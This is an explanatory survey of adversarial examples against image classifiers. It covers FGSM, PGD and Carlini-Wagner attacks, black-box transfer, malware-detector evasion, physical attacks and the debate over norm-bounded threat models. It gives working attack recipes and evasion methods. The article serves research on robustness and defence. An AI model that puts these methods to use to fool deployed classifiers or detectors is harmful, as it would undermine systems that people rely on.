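# Adversarial examples and ImageNet robustness: what norm-bounded attacks have and have not revealed

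## What is an adversarial example, and how is one found?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known cases are photographs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted the pixels of a picture of a panda by about one brightness level out of 256, and GoogLeNet, a neural network trained to recognise objects, labelled the result a gibbon. A person sees no difference between the two pictures. Szegedy and colleagues had reported the effect in 2013, and many researchers have since worked on finding such inputs and building classifiers that withstand them. Most of this work considers only changes within a fixed mathematical bound. Researchers have also asked whether a classifier that resists such changes makes fewer errors on images affected by blur or bad weather, or on photographs from a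 new source, where no attacker is involved.

NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, classifies these attacks as evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the input to a trained model, as distinct from poisoning attacks, which tamper with a model's training.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function. Its input x is a list of n pixel values between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). In a colour image, each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue. The classifier outputs one score per class, Z₁(x), Z₂(x) and so on, called logits. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people read as probabilities. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest of these numbers.

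A loss function J(x, y) measures how badly the model's output for x fits the correct label y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. It is close to zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Training lowers the average loss over many labelled images by using the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter of the network.

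Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes these slopes, can also compute them for pixels. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel value, written ∇J(x, y), and changes the image in the direction that raises the loss.

Three datasets recur throughout the literature.

| Dataset | Content | Usual image size | Values per image | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
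| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | small pictures of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 |
| ImageNet | photographs of objects and animals | 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 |

MNIST has 60,000 training images, and CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. Experiments on these two datasets take little compute, and many of the early findings come only from them. The input size for ImageNet pictures varies by network, and some networks take them at 299 × 299.

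### Norms, budgets and threat models

To say that a change is small, one needs a measure of size. If x′ is the altered image, the change δ = x′ − x is a list of n numbers, and an L_p norm condenses that list into one:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Four members of the family matter here.

- L_0, a limiting case, is the number of entries that changed at all, however much each one changed.
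- L_1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.
- L_2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squares.
- L_infinity is the largest change to any single value.

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm. The images within ε of x form the norm ball around x. With the L_infinity norm and ε = 4/255, the ball contains every image whose values all lie within four brightness levels of the original, so it is a box centred on x. An L_2 ball is round. An attack that must stay inside the ball is called a norm-bounded attack.

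The budget is one part of a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that nobody can test a claim of robustness without a threat model, because an attacker with no limits could replace the picture.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, which is harder. An attacker could in principle carry out an untargeted attack by running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image.

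A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute its gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or has access only to other models. Assuming white-box access tests the worst case and follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

### The best small change to a linear score

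The simplest attack comes from a calculation about a linear model. Suppose a classifier computes the score w·x + b, where w is a list of n weights and b is a constant. Adding δ to the image changes the score by

w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

An attacker with an L_infinity budget may choose each δᵢ independently between −ε and +ε, and so can maximise each term wᵢδᵢ separately. The largest value of wᵢδᵢ is ε|wᵢ|, which the attacker gets by setting δᵢ to +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative. The best perturbation is therefore δ = ε·sign(w), which raises the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), or ε times the L_1 norm of the weights. If the weights have average magnitude m, the rise is εmn. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this rise grows with the number of pixels, n, while the budget per pixel stays fixed, and they based their explanation of why adversarial examples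 exist on this.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.001, some positive and some negative, and ε = 4/255, or about 0.0157, the aligned perturbation moves the score by 0.0157 × 0.001 × 150,528, which is about 2.4. If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two classes, the odds change by a factor of almost 11. A classifier that gave the right class a probability of 90% would then give it about 46%.

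If a coin toss instead decides the sign of each change, every value still moves by 4/255, but the terms mostly cancel. A sum of n independent terms of size εm typically has size εm√n, here about 0.006, which changes the odds by well under 1%. The aligned perturbation produces a shift √150,528 ≈ 388 times as large.

The two perturbations have the same size in every norm and differ only in direction. Testing a classifier with random noise therefore reveals little about its worst case. The aligned perturbation's effect is 388 standard deviations from the mean effect of random perturbations, so no realistic number of random trials would produce one as large.

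A perturbation that moves all n values by ε has an L_2 length of ε√n, in this case about 6.1. A change in one colour value from fully dark to fully bright has an L_2 length of 1. The corners of this L_infinity ball are therefore far from the original image in straight-line distance, although no single value moves by more than four levels.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image a straight-line approximation may serve:

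J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + ∇J(x, y)·δ

The gradient now plays the part of the weights, and the same argument gives the best perturbation for the approximation. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

The attacker computes one gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the whole budget, ε. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives a targeted version, in which the attacker steps against the gradient of the loss for the target class t, so x′ = x − ε · sign(∇J(x, t)). In both cases, the attacker then clips any value outside the valid range so that the result is still an image. For L_2 budgets, the attacker uses the gradient itself, scaled to length ε, instead of its signs.

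The method is exact on a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack, with a budget of 0.25, raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. At the same budget, a deeper network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. This budget is a quarter of the brightness range, which is a large change for a photograph, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them after the attack.

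The straight-line approximation may not hold for larger perturbations. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the error rate under FGSM on ImageNet was around 63 to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels. Increasing the budget sixteenfold barely helped the attacker, presumably because the slope at the original image is a poor predictor of the loss 32 levels away.

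### Projected gradient descent

The natural remedy is to take smaller steps and measure the slope again after each one. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had turned FGSM into an iterative attack of this kind. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) generalised the approach by treating an attack as an optimisation problem in which the goal is to find the point in the norm ball where the loss is highest. The paper's method, projected gradient descent (PGD), works as follows for an L_infinity budget.

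1. Pick a random starting point x₀ inside the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project back into the ball. Any value that has moved more than ε from the original returns to exactly ε away, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 returns to the nearest end of that range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. If there is computing time to spare, begin again from another random point and keep the most damaging result.

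Steps 2 and 3 together are

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ, y)) )

where Π stands for the projection. (The attacker is climbing the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word; the name refers to descent on its negative.) In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the budget was 8 brightness levels and the step size was 2.

Gradient ascent finds a local peak of the loss, which may not be the highest in the ball. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart, in directions nearly at right angles to one another, but the loss at those peaks was almost the same. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks than PGD does, but conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist where such searches rarely reach. The evidence is also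 limited to small images and to networks whose gradients could guide the attack.

### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is its adversarial counterpart. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines true robust accuracy as the fraction of test images for which no perturbation within the budget causes a wrong answer.

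Nobody can check that definition by trying every possible image. In an ordinary digital image, a budget of four levels allows up to nine settings for each value, so a single ball can contain as many as 9^150,528 images for ImageNet. Researchers therefore run the strongest attacks they have and report the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists by producing one. If an attack fails, either there is no adversarial example or the attack missed it. Images with missed examples still count as correctly classified, so the measured figure can be higher than the true one for those test images, but never lower. Only a proof that covers the whole ball could give a lower bound on the true figure.

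One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks shows the size of the effect. They trained it to resist attacks within 8 levels, then attacked it in several ways within the same limit.

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| FGSM, one step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

A report based on FGSM alone would have overstated this network's robustness by at least ten percentage points. Extra starting points can also lower the measured accuracy. On the MNIST network from the same work, accuracy fell from 93.2% under 40 steps from one starting point to 89.3% under 100 steps from each of 20. Researchers now commonly run several different attacks, often a standard set called AutoAttack, and count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them.

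Small test samples also make measured accuracy less certain. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) evaluated ImageNet models on 1,000 randomly chosen images. With a sample of that size, an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about three percentage points in either direction, in addition to any error from adversarial examples the attacks failed to find.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

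FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the highest loss within it. One can also turn the problem round, fix the wrong answer, and look for the smallest change that produces it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built the best-known attack of this kind. For the L_2 norm and a target class t, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term keeps the change small. The second pushes the classifier towards t, by way of the function

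f(x′) = max( largest Zᵢ(x′) among the classes other than t − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The difference inside the brackets is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score. It is zero when the two are tied and negative when the target scores highest. The constant κ (kappa) sets how large the target's lead must be. At κ = 0 any lead is enough, and a larger one doesn't improve the objective.

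The constant c sets the weight on reaching the target class relative to keeping the change to the image small. If c is too small, the search stays near the original image and never reaches the target class. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore used 20 rounds of binary search to find the smallest c that worked, with 10,000 steps of gradient descent in each round.

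To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, they rewrote each one as ½(tanh(vᵢ) + 1), where tanh is a smooth function with values between −1 and 1, and searched over v. Any v then gives a valid image, so pixel values don't need to be clipped during gradient descent.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. Cross-entropy, which earlier work had favoured, came last. They attributed this to the softmax, whose output is almost flat where the classifier is confident. For objectives built on that output, they measured an average slope of about one millionth at the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c suits the whole search. Logits change much more evenly between the two images.

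They then attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with no defence, using versions of the attack for three norms. The L_infinity results can be compared with those of the gradient-sign attacks. Each cell gives the average size of the change in successful attacks, on the scale from 0 to 1, and the success rate.

| Attack | Any wrong class | Random target class | Least likely target class |
|---|---|---|---|
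| FGSM | 0.004, 100% | 0.064, 2% | 0% |
| Iterated gradient sign | 0.004, 100% | 0.01, 99% | 0.03, 98% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.004, 100% | 0.006, 100% | 0.01, 100% |

One brightness level is 1/255, or about 0.004. When any wrong answer counted as success, a change of one level was enough for all three attacks, and the crude one-step method did as well as the elaborate one. The attacks differed only when the goal was a specific answer.

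The attack changed images by an average L_2 distance of 0.32 to reach any wrong class and 0.96 to reach a randomly chosen one. A distance of 0.32 spread evenly over the 268,203 values of a 299 × 299 image changes each value by about a sixth of a brightness level. An image file cannot store a fraction of a level, so Carlini and Wagner rounded their results to whole levels. Where rounding spoiled an attack, they repaired it by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

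Researchers need to run a minimum-distance attack only once per image to measure accuracy at every budget. The accuracy at a given budget is the share of images for which the smallest successful change found exceeds that budget. These figures are still upper bounds, because the attack may miss the nearest adversarial example.

In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”* (2022), Carlini judged that using gradient descent had been the right choice but that the attack was too complicated. Its refinements had each gained something like 5% while making the attack slower and less clear, and he thought PGD was better because it was simpler.

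### Attack transfer

All three methods need the gradient of the model under attack. An attacker without it can often use another model's gradient instead, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made for one classifier also fools another, even one with a different architecture or different training images. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, or on labels collected by querying the target, then runs a white-box attack on the substitute and submits the result to the target. A high κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack helps with this, and Carlini and Wagner used the resulting high-confidence examples to transfer an attack from an undefended model to a defended one.

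Other black-box attacks rely on queries alone. Dong and colleagues separate those that use the model's output probabilities from those that use only its predicted label. With probabilities, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the output changes. Changing one value at a time would take more than 150,000 queries to estimate a single gradient for an ImageNet image, so some methods change all the values at once in random directions and combine the results. With only the predicted label, an attacker can start from an image the model already misclassifies and move along the boundary between right and wrong answers, getting closer to the original image.

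How well adversarial examples transfer depends heavily on the substitute network used to make them. The CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell to 45.8% under white-box PGD kept 64.2% against PGD examples made on an independently trained copy. Against examples from a copy trained in the ordinary way, it kept 86.0%, barely below its clean accuracy. A defender who tested only with the second substitute would have thought the network almost fully robust. Carlini and colleagues put white-box tests first because robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse.

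That implication assumes that the white-box attack searches well. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples, which reduced its error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Examples made with the same budget against the original, undefended network still gave the trained network an error of 19.6%. The ball around some of those images must therefore have contained adversarial examples that the white-box attack failed to find, even though it used the trained network's own gradients.

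## Why did research settle on small perturbations?

The limit on how far an attacker may change an input predates attacks on photographs. It began in research on spam filters and malware detectors, where it represented the work an attacker had to do. Researchers on image classifiers kept the mathematics but used the limit for other purposes. Some used it to ensure that the correct label stayed the same, and others used it to compare defences by a common standard. Critics later asked whether it still described any attacker.

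### Spam filters and malware detectors

Spammers learned early to misspell the words that filters associate with spam and to add words common in legitimate email. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) and *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) treated this contest as a machine learning problem. Early work on evasion covered only linear classifiers and others with similarly simple boundaries. Researchers mostly let the attacker alter any feature of a message but limited the number or total cost of the alterations.

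Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, extended the attack to non-linear classifiers, including neural networks. Their detector computes a score g(x), which is positive for a malicious input. Starting from a malicious input x₀, the attacker solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

where d is a distance and d_max the budget. Biggio and colleagues used projected gradient descent for this, four years before Mądry and colleagues applied it to deep image classifiers. They held that the right distance depends on the application and should reflect the attacker's effort. For a spammer, it might be the number of words that can change before the message loses its meaning.

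They illustrated the attack on MNIST, where they made a linear classifier mistake a 3 for a 7. The attack could change the image by an L_1 distance of up to 5,000 brightness levels, an average of about six for each of the 784 pixels. The altered digit looked only faintly like a 7.

Biggio and colleagues' main experiment concerned malware in PDF files. A PDF contains objects labelled with keywords, and the detector counted how often each keyword occurred. Removing an object may corrupt the file, but anyone can add objects by appending a new version of the document. The researchers therefore allowed the counts only to rise, so d_max was the maximum number of keywords the attacker could add. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files. A linear detector missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. An attacker who could not see the detector did nearly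 as well by training a substitute on 100 files that the detector had labelled.

Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the networks' output, where the gradient is close to zero and the search stops. They added a term that pulled the search towards known harmless files, and the search then found many of the evasions it had missed. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits this work with the first evidence that an attacker could evade non-linear malware detectors, which earlier results had suggested were safe.

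### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did not start from an attacker. They were studying what the units of a network represent and how stable its answers are. Researchers had assumed that a network which classifies an image correctly would also classify its near neighbours correctly, because a tiny change to a picture does not normally change what the picture shows. To test this, they looked for the smallest change r that would turn an image x into a chosen class l:

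minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Computing exact solutions is infeasible for a deep network. Szegedy and colleagues approximated them with L-BFGS, an optimisation algorithm that uses successive gradients to estimate how the slope changes. They used it to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for class l, and searched over values of the weight.

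"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported a close adversarial example for every image tried on every network. Some of these examples made AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, label unrelated photographs as ostriches. Over 64 examples, the typical change to a pixel value was 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness levels. On MNIST, changes averaging about 0.06 reduced one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hardly readable to a person but left 51% of answers correct.

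Adversarial examples made for one network could also fool others. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set in half, then trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third on the other. Examples made for one of the first two networks caused an error rate of 26.2% on the other and 5.9% on the third. When the researchers enlarged the changes to an average of 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of that size caused an error rate under 3%. These results suggested that the errors did not depend on a single training run.

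Szegedy and colleagues named the inputs "adversarial examples". They wanted the change to be small so that the original label would remain correct, and their reasoning did not link its size to the attacker's effort.

### From a finding to a standard problem

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues gave a more exact reason for limiting the size of perturbations. An ordinary digital image stores 256 levels per value and discards finer differences. They therefore expected a classifier to assign the same class to an image and its perturbed copy whenever ‖δ‖_∞, the largest change to any one value, is below some ε small enough that the camera or file format would discard the change. This argument supports limiting the largest change rather than the straight-line distance between the two images.

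"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argued that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than the precision of an 8-bit image, but its experiments went beyond that limit. Its MNIST budget of 0.25 is about 64 of the 256 gray levels, and the only justification for it was that people could still read the digits. The paper's fast gradient sign method also needed much less computation than L-BFGS, which made it practical to train on adversarial examples.

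Carlini recalled that several papers before his 2016 work with Wagner either never defined what they meant by "close" or optimised an unusual distance function. He thought that their attack, which had versions for the common norms, had helped make those norms standard.

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into a single formula in 2017:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

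Here θ stands for the network's parameters, J for the loss and S for the set of permitted perturbations. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training against it. If the loss stays small for every δ in S, no permitted attack can succeed, including those not yet invented. Mądry and colleagues traced such formulations back to the statistician Abraham Wald, and Globerson and Roweis had used one in 2006 against an adversary who deletes features. Mądry and colleagues added evidence that ordinary gradient methods could make progress on the problem for deep networks. They also published their code and invited others to attack their models.

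The formula works for any S. Mądry and colleagues wanted S to capture which images look similar to a person, but they used the L_infinity ball and left better measures of similarity to future research. Most of the field kept using the ball. In July 2018, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, listed well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a random test image and may change it by at most ε in some L_p norm.

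### The case for the norm ball

Fixing a norm and a budget let researchers make the kind of testable claim that Carlini and colleagues ask for. For example, anyone can disprove the claim that a network keeps 50% accuracy against any L_infinity change of up to 8/255 by finding enough counterexamples. Groups that used the same dataset, norm and budget could also compare their results, which later made public leaderboards such as RobustBench possible.

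Using a norm ball also removes the need to label attacked images by hand, because every image in the ball takes the label of the image at its centre. Larger changes require human judgement, since a sufficiently altered 3 may have become an 8. The ball suits gradient methods too, because an attacker can easily project an image that falls outside it back in. No comparably simple step turns an arbitrary image into the nearest one that a person would find natural.

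Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would generalise to harder problems. Goodfellow co-authored both papers, so this account is first-hand.

Worst-case tests can also be useful when no attacker is expected. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas a search for the worst case may find it directly. They add that researchers can also use these tests to measure progress towards human abilities, because small perturbations can reduce a highly accurate classifier to random guessing.

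### What failure inside the ball implies

Carlini and colleagues called the bounded threat model "highly limited" but still defended it. They argued that failure against bounded perturbations "almost certainly" implies failure against realistic attackers, while accepting that robustness to these perturbations does not imply robustness to such attackers.

If a real attacker can submit every input in the norm ball, then the attacker can use any adversarial example found there. A person who uploads a forbidden picture to a website is close to this position, because they can edit the file freely, including by tiny amounts.

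R does not contain all of B when the attacker cannot set the input values directly. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for malware and language. For the PDF detector, a ball of ten keyword changes includes files with ten keywords removed, but the attacker can only add keywords. A detector that errs only when keywords are removed would fail inside the ball and still be safe from this attacker. Biggio and colleagues avoided the mismatch by building this constraint into their attack. Physical objects raise a similar problem, because the attacker controls the paint on a sign and not the pixels in a passing car's camera. Distance, angle and light all alter the image and may erase a faint pattern.

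The attacker must also be able to find the example. PGD uses the model's gradients, which few outsiders can see. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social network might ban a user after the first forbidden upload, which would leave almost no queries to search with. Carlini and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for digital inputs and for attackers with plenty of information about the model.

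None of this supports the converse, because R usually contains much that is outside B. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many public attempts to break it within its L_infinity limit of 0.3. They treated every pixel within two steps of a bright one as foreground, left the foreground unchanged, and changed the background as much as they liked. The digits remained easy to read, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack, which required no knowledge of the network, they drew a single line across each digit at a random angle. The median number of tries before an error was six.

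### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to begin from attackers who might exist. They sorted attackers by what each one is free to submit.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given input, with changes that no person can detect | none that they found compelling |
| Content-preserving perturbation | a given input with any changes, as long as its content survives | an illegal stream of a boxing match |
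| Non-suspicious input | anything that a person would take for a real input | a disguise that must get past both a face-recognition camera and guards |
| Content-constrained input | anything that carries the required content or function | spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | anything at all | unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

In the boxing example, someone streams a pay-per-view match to people who have not paid, and an automated system compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast. The pirate must keep the match watchable but does not need to hide the changes, because the viewers also want the stream to stay up and will tolerate odd cropping or a large border. Pirates already alter streams in these ways, and some film a television screen.

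The norm-bounded rules come closest to the first row of the table. Gilmer and colleagues could find no product or service whose attackers would need that degree of stealth. Attackers may prefer a change that is harder to notice, because it is easier to deny or goes undetected for longer, but if an invisible change fails, they can try a visible one or start from a different picture. A small L_p norm is also a poor proxy for what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no specific security concern. They exempted earlier research on spam, malware and network intrusion, and studies of small perturbations that made no claim about security.

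"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" introduced a simple check called the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Every defence the paper surveyed misclassified some unmodified images, so every one was open to this attack. Many misclassified more of these images than the undefended model did, which made them more vulnerable to the attack.

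### Replies to the objection

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors' claim in their paper that a classifier that errs over a larger volume of possible inputs should only be easier to attack. He argued that volume is usually the wrong measure. The fast gradient sign method produces a single point for each image, so the points it reaches have zero volume, yet an undefended model misclassifies most of them. Attackers want errors that are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, so unrelated mistakes on ordinary photographs may be less useful to them, even if there are more of those mistakes.

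He proposed weighing clean against robust accuracy according to how often an attacker is present. If a share q of inputs comes from attackers, expected accuracy is

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy

A defence that lowers clean accuracy by a and raises robust accuracy by b is worth having when q, the fraction of inputs that are attacked, is greater than a/(a + b). For a defence called adversarial logit pairing, the threshold was 7.1%. However, b was measured with a ten-step attack, and a stronger attack would presumably have made b smaller and the threshold higher. The calculation also assumes that attackers obey the norm bound, which was the assumption in dispute.

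Work on small perturbations can also be defended without the claim about security. Goodfellow noted that it could be useful as basic research into deep networks, with possible consequences for security later. Gilmer and colleagues did not dispute this, but they reported that the best solutions to the toy problem, which train directly on the bounded attack, seemed not to generalise to other threat models. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post on their paper, compared the field to a person looking for a lost key only under a streetlight.

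Carlini wrote in 2022 that he should have said more about attacks without a norm limit, since an attacker may make very large changes or build an input from scratch. He explained that researchers study constrained attacks because they are harder, and whoever can do the harder task can do the easier one. This is a good reason to design attacks under a norm limit. But a constrained attacker is easier to defend against than an unconstrained one, so a defense that stops only the constrained attacker may mean little.

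### Physical attacks and observed attackers

Researchers have also attacked classifiers in the physical world, using printed adversarial images that still fooled a classifier when photographed. Evtimov and colleagues put stickers on stop signs, and Sharif and colleagues designed glasses that made a face-recognition system misidentify the wearer as someone else. An adversarial patch is a printed image that an attacker places in a scene, choosing its pixels freely and leaving the rest of the picture unchanged.

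Most of these attacks are not norm-bounded. The stickers on the stop signs were plain to see, and Gilmer and colleagues could fit them within a norm bound only by limiting the number of changed pixels (an L_0 measure) and setting that limit fairly high. Physical attacks have to be conspicuous because they must work from different viewpoints and in different lighting. They show that classifiers can fail on real objects, but not that an attacker would benefit from making the change invisible.

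Gilmer and colleagues asked whether anyone with the supposed motive would use this method. A person who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag, which takes no expertise and works from every angle. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway. Carlini and colleagues also doubted that real adversaries have much financial reason to attack self-driving cars.

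Similar reasoning applies to the other popular examples. A checkpoint guard may compare the visitor with the photograph the system returns, so an intruder would do better to wear a good prosthetic mask than patterned glasses, because the mask might also fool the guard. Drivers who want to avoid traffic cameras can buy a clear spray meant to overexpose photographs of the licence plate. If a forged cheque fools only the machine, the bank is likely to reverse the deposit soon after a teller sees the image.

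The attacks documented in these papers are cruder than any in the research on norm balls. Spammers misspell words or put their message into an image made from scratch. Malware writers encrypt the harmful part of a program and randomise the code that decrypts it. Hackers claimed to have broken the iPhone X's face recognition soon after the phone's release. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects hot dogs in pictures, posted mistakes they had provoked, and Gilmer and colleagues recreated several, including a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. None of these attackers had to stay within a small distance of a randomly chosen test image.

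This evidence is limited because Gilmer and colleagues chose their cases to support an argument and did not count incidents. Little was at stake in fooling a hot-dog app, and attacks that people cannot see are also less likely to be discovered. The cases do show that attackers have simple methods that work, which weakens any claim that the norm ball describes their usual behaviour. Gilmer and colleagues point to a better model for research, a spam filter that addressed an attack already taking place. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley found that spammers were misspelling typical spam words and built a classifier to resist that tactic, though it still made errors.

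### Random changes instead of the worst one

Where accidents are the concern and no attacker is present, one can keep the ball and drop the search for the worst point in it. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a classifier's answer stays correct under a random change:

PR(x, ε) = probability that f(x + δ) = y, with δ drawn at random from the ball of radius ε

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods by this measure, using 229 models and seven datasets. They argue that it suits many applications better than a worst-case measure, because engineers can often accept a small risk of error and cannot remove it entirely.

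Their CIFAR-10 results for one network design show how far the two measures can diverge. The noise is uniform and changes each value by at most 0.03 (about 8 brightness levels) or 0.12 (about 31 levels). The noise columns cover only images that the network classified correctly before noise was added.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Still correct under noise of 0.03 | Still correct under noise of 0.12 |
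|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| on images with random noise | 94.2% | 0.1% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| on PGD examples | 83.8% | 49.5% | 99.6% | 94.9% |

Almost all random changes of 0.03 fail to make the ordinary network misclassify an image, but PGD finds one that does for every image. Adversarial examples can therefore exist near every test image while filling only a tiny fraction of the ball around it, so robustness to random noise does not protect against an attacker who uses gradients.

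The average can also hide individual images that are vulnerable to random changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore report the share of initially correctly classified images that stay correctly classified under at least 99% of random changes. At a noise level of 0.03, this share was 89.8% for the ordinary network and 98.0% for the one trained on PGD examples.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and they tentatively suggest there may be little practical need for methods aimed at random noise alone. However, the comparison depends on whether it counts all test images or only those the network classifies correctly without noise. Multiplying clean accuracy by the share of correct classifications that survive the noise gives a rough figure for all test images. At a noise level of 0.03, this figure is about 93% for both the ordinary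 network and the noise-trained one, and about 84% for the network trained on PGD examples, so a user who expects only mild noise would do better without adversarial training. At 0.12, the PGD-trained network does best at about 80%, compared with about 66% for the noise-trained network and 45% for the ordinary one.

A probability also depends on the noise distribution the tester chooses. Changing the distribution made little difference to the network trained on PGD examples. Under Gaussian noise at the 0.12 setting, that network kept 91.5% of its correct answers, compared with 70.5% for a network trained on Gaussian noise and 30.6% for the ordinary network. However, all of these distributions alter each pixel separately, unlike blur, fog or a change of camera angle.

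## Why did most defences fail?

Most of the defences that researchers re-tested between 2016 and 2020 were far weaker than their developers had claimed. The defences had usually made adversarial examples harder for standard attacks to find without removing them, and the developers had taken the failed attacks as evidence of robustness.

### Gradient masking

Suppose a defender rounds every pixel value to one of 16 brightness levels (0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255), instead of the original 256, before the classifier f receives the image. If g is the rounding, the defended classifier computes f(g(x)) for an image x. As a pixel value rises, g stays constant between thresholds and jumps by 17 at each one. Its slope is therefore zero everywhere except at the jumps, where the slope is undefined.

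By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to a pixel value is the slope of g multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the rounded value. The product is zero, so PGD moves each value by α · sign(0), which is also zero, and the attack never leaves its starting point. Because of this effect, called gradient masking, a defender who tested only with PGD would measure a robust accuracy close to the clean accuracy.

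Rounding pixel values does little to remove the adversarial examples. The linear classifier described earlier has 150,528 input values and weights of size 0.001, and the attack can change each value by up to four brightness levels. If pixel values are spread evenly, a shift of four levels moves a value across a rounding threshold about 4 times in 17, and each crossing changes the rounded value by 17 levels. The average change after rounding is therefore still four levels, and the aligned perturbation still moves the score by about 2.4.

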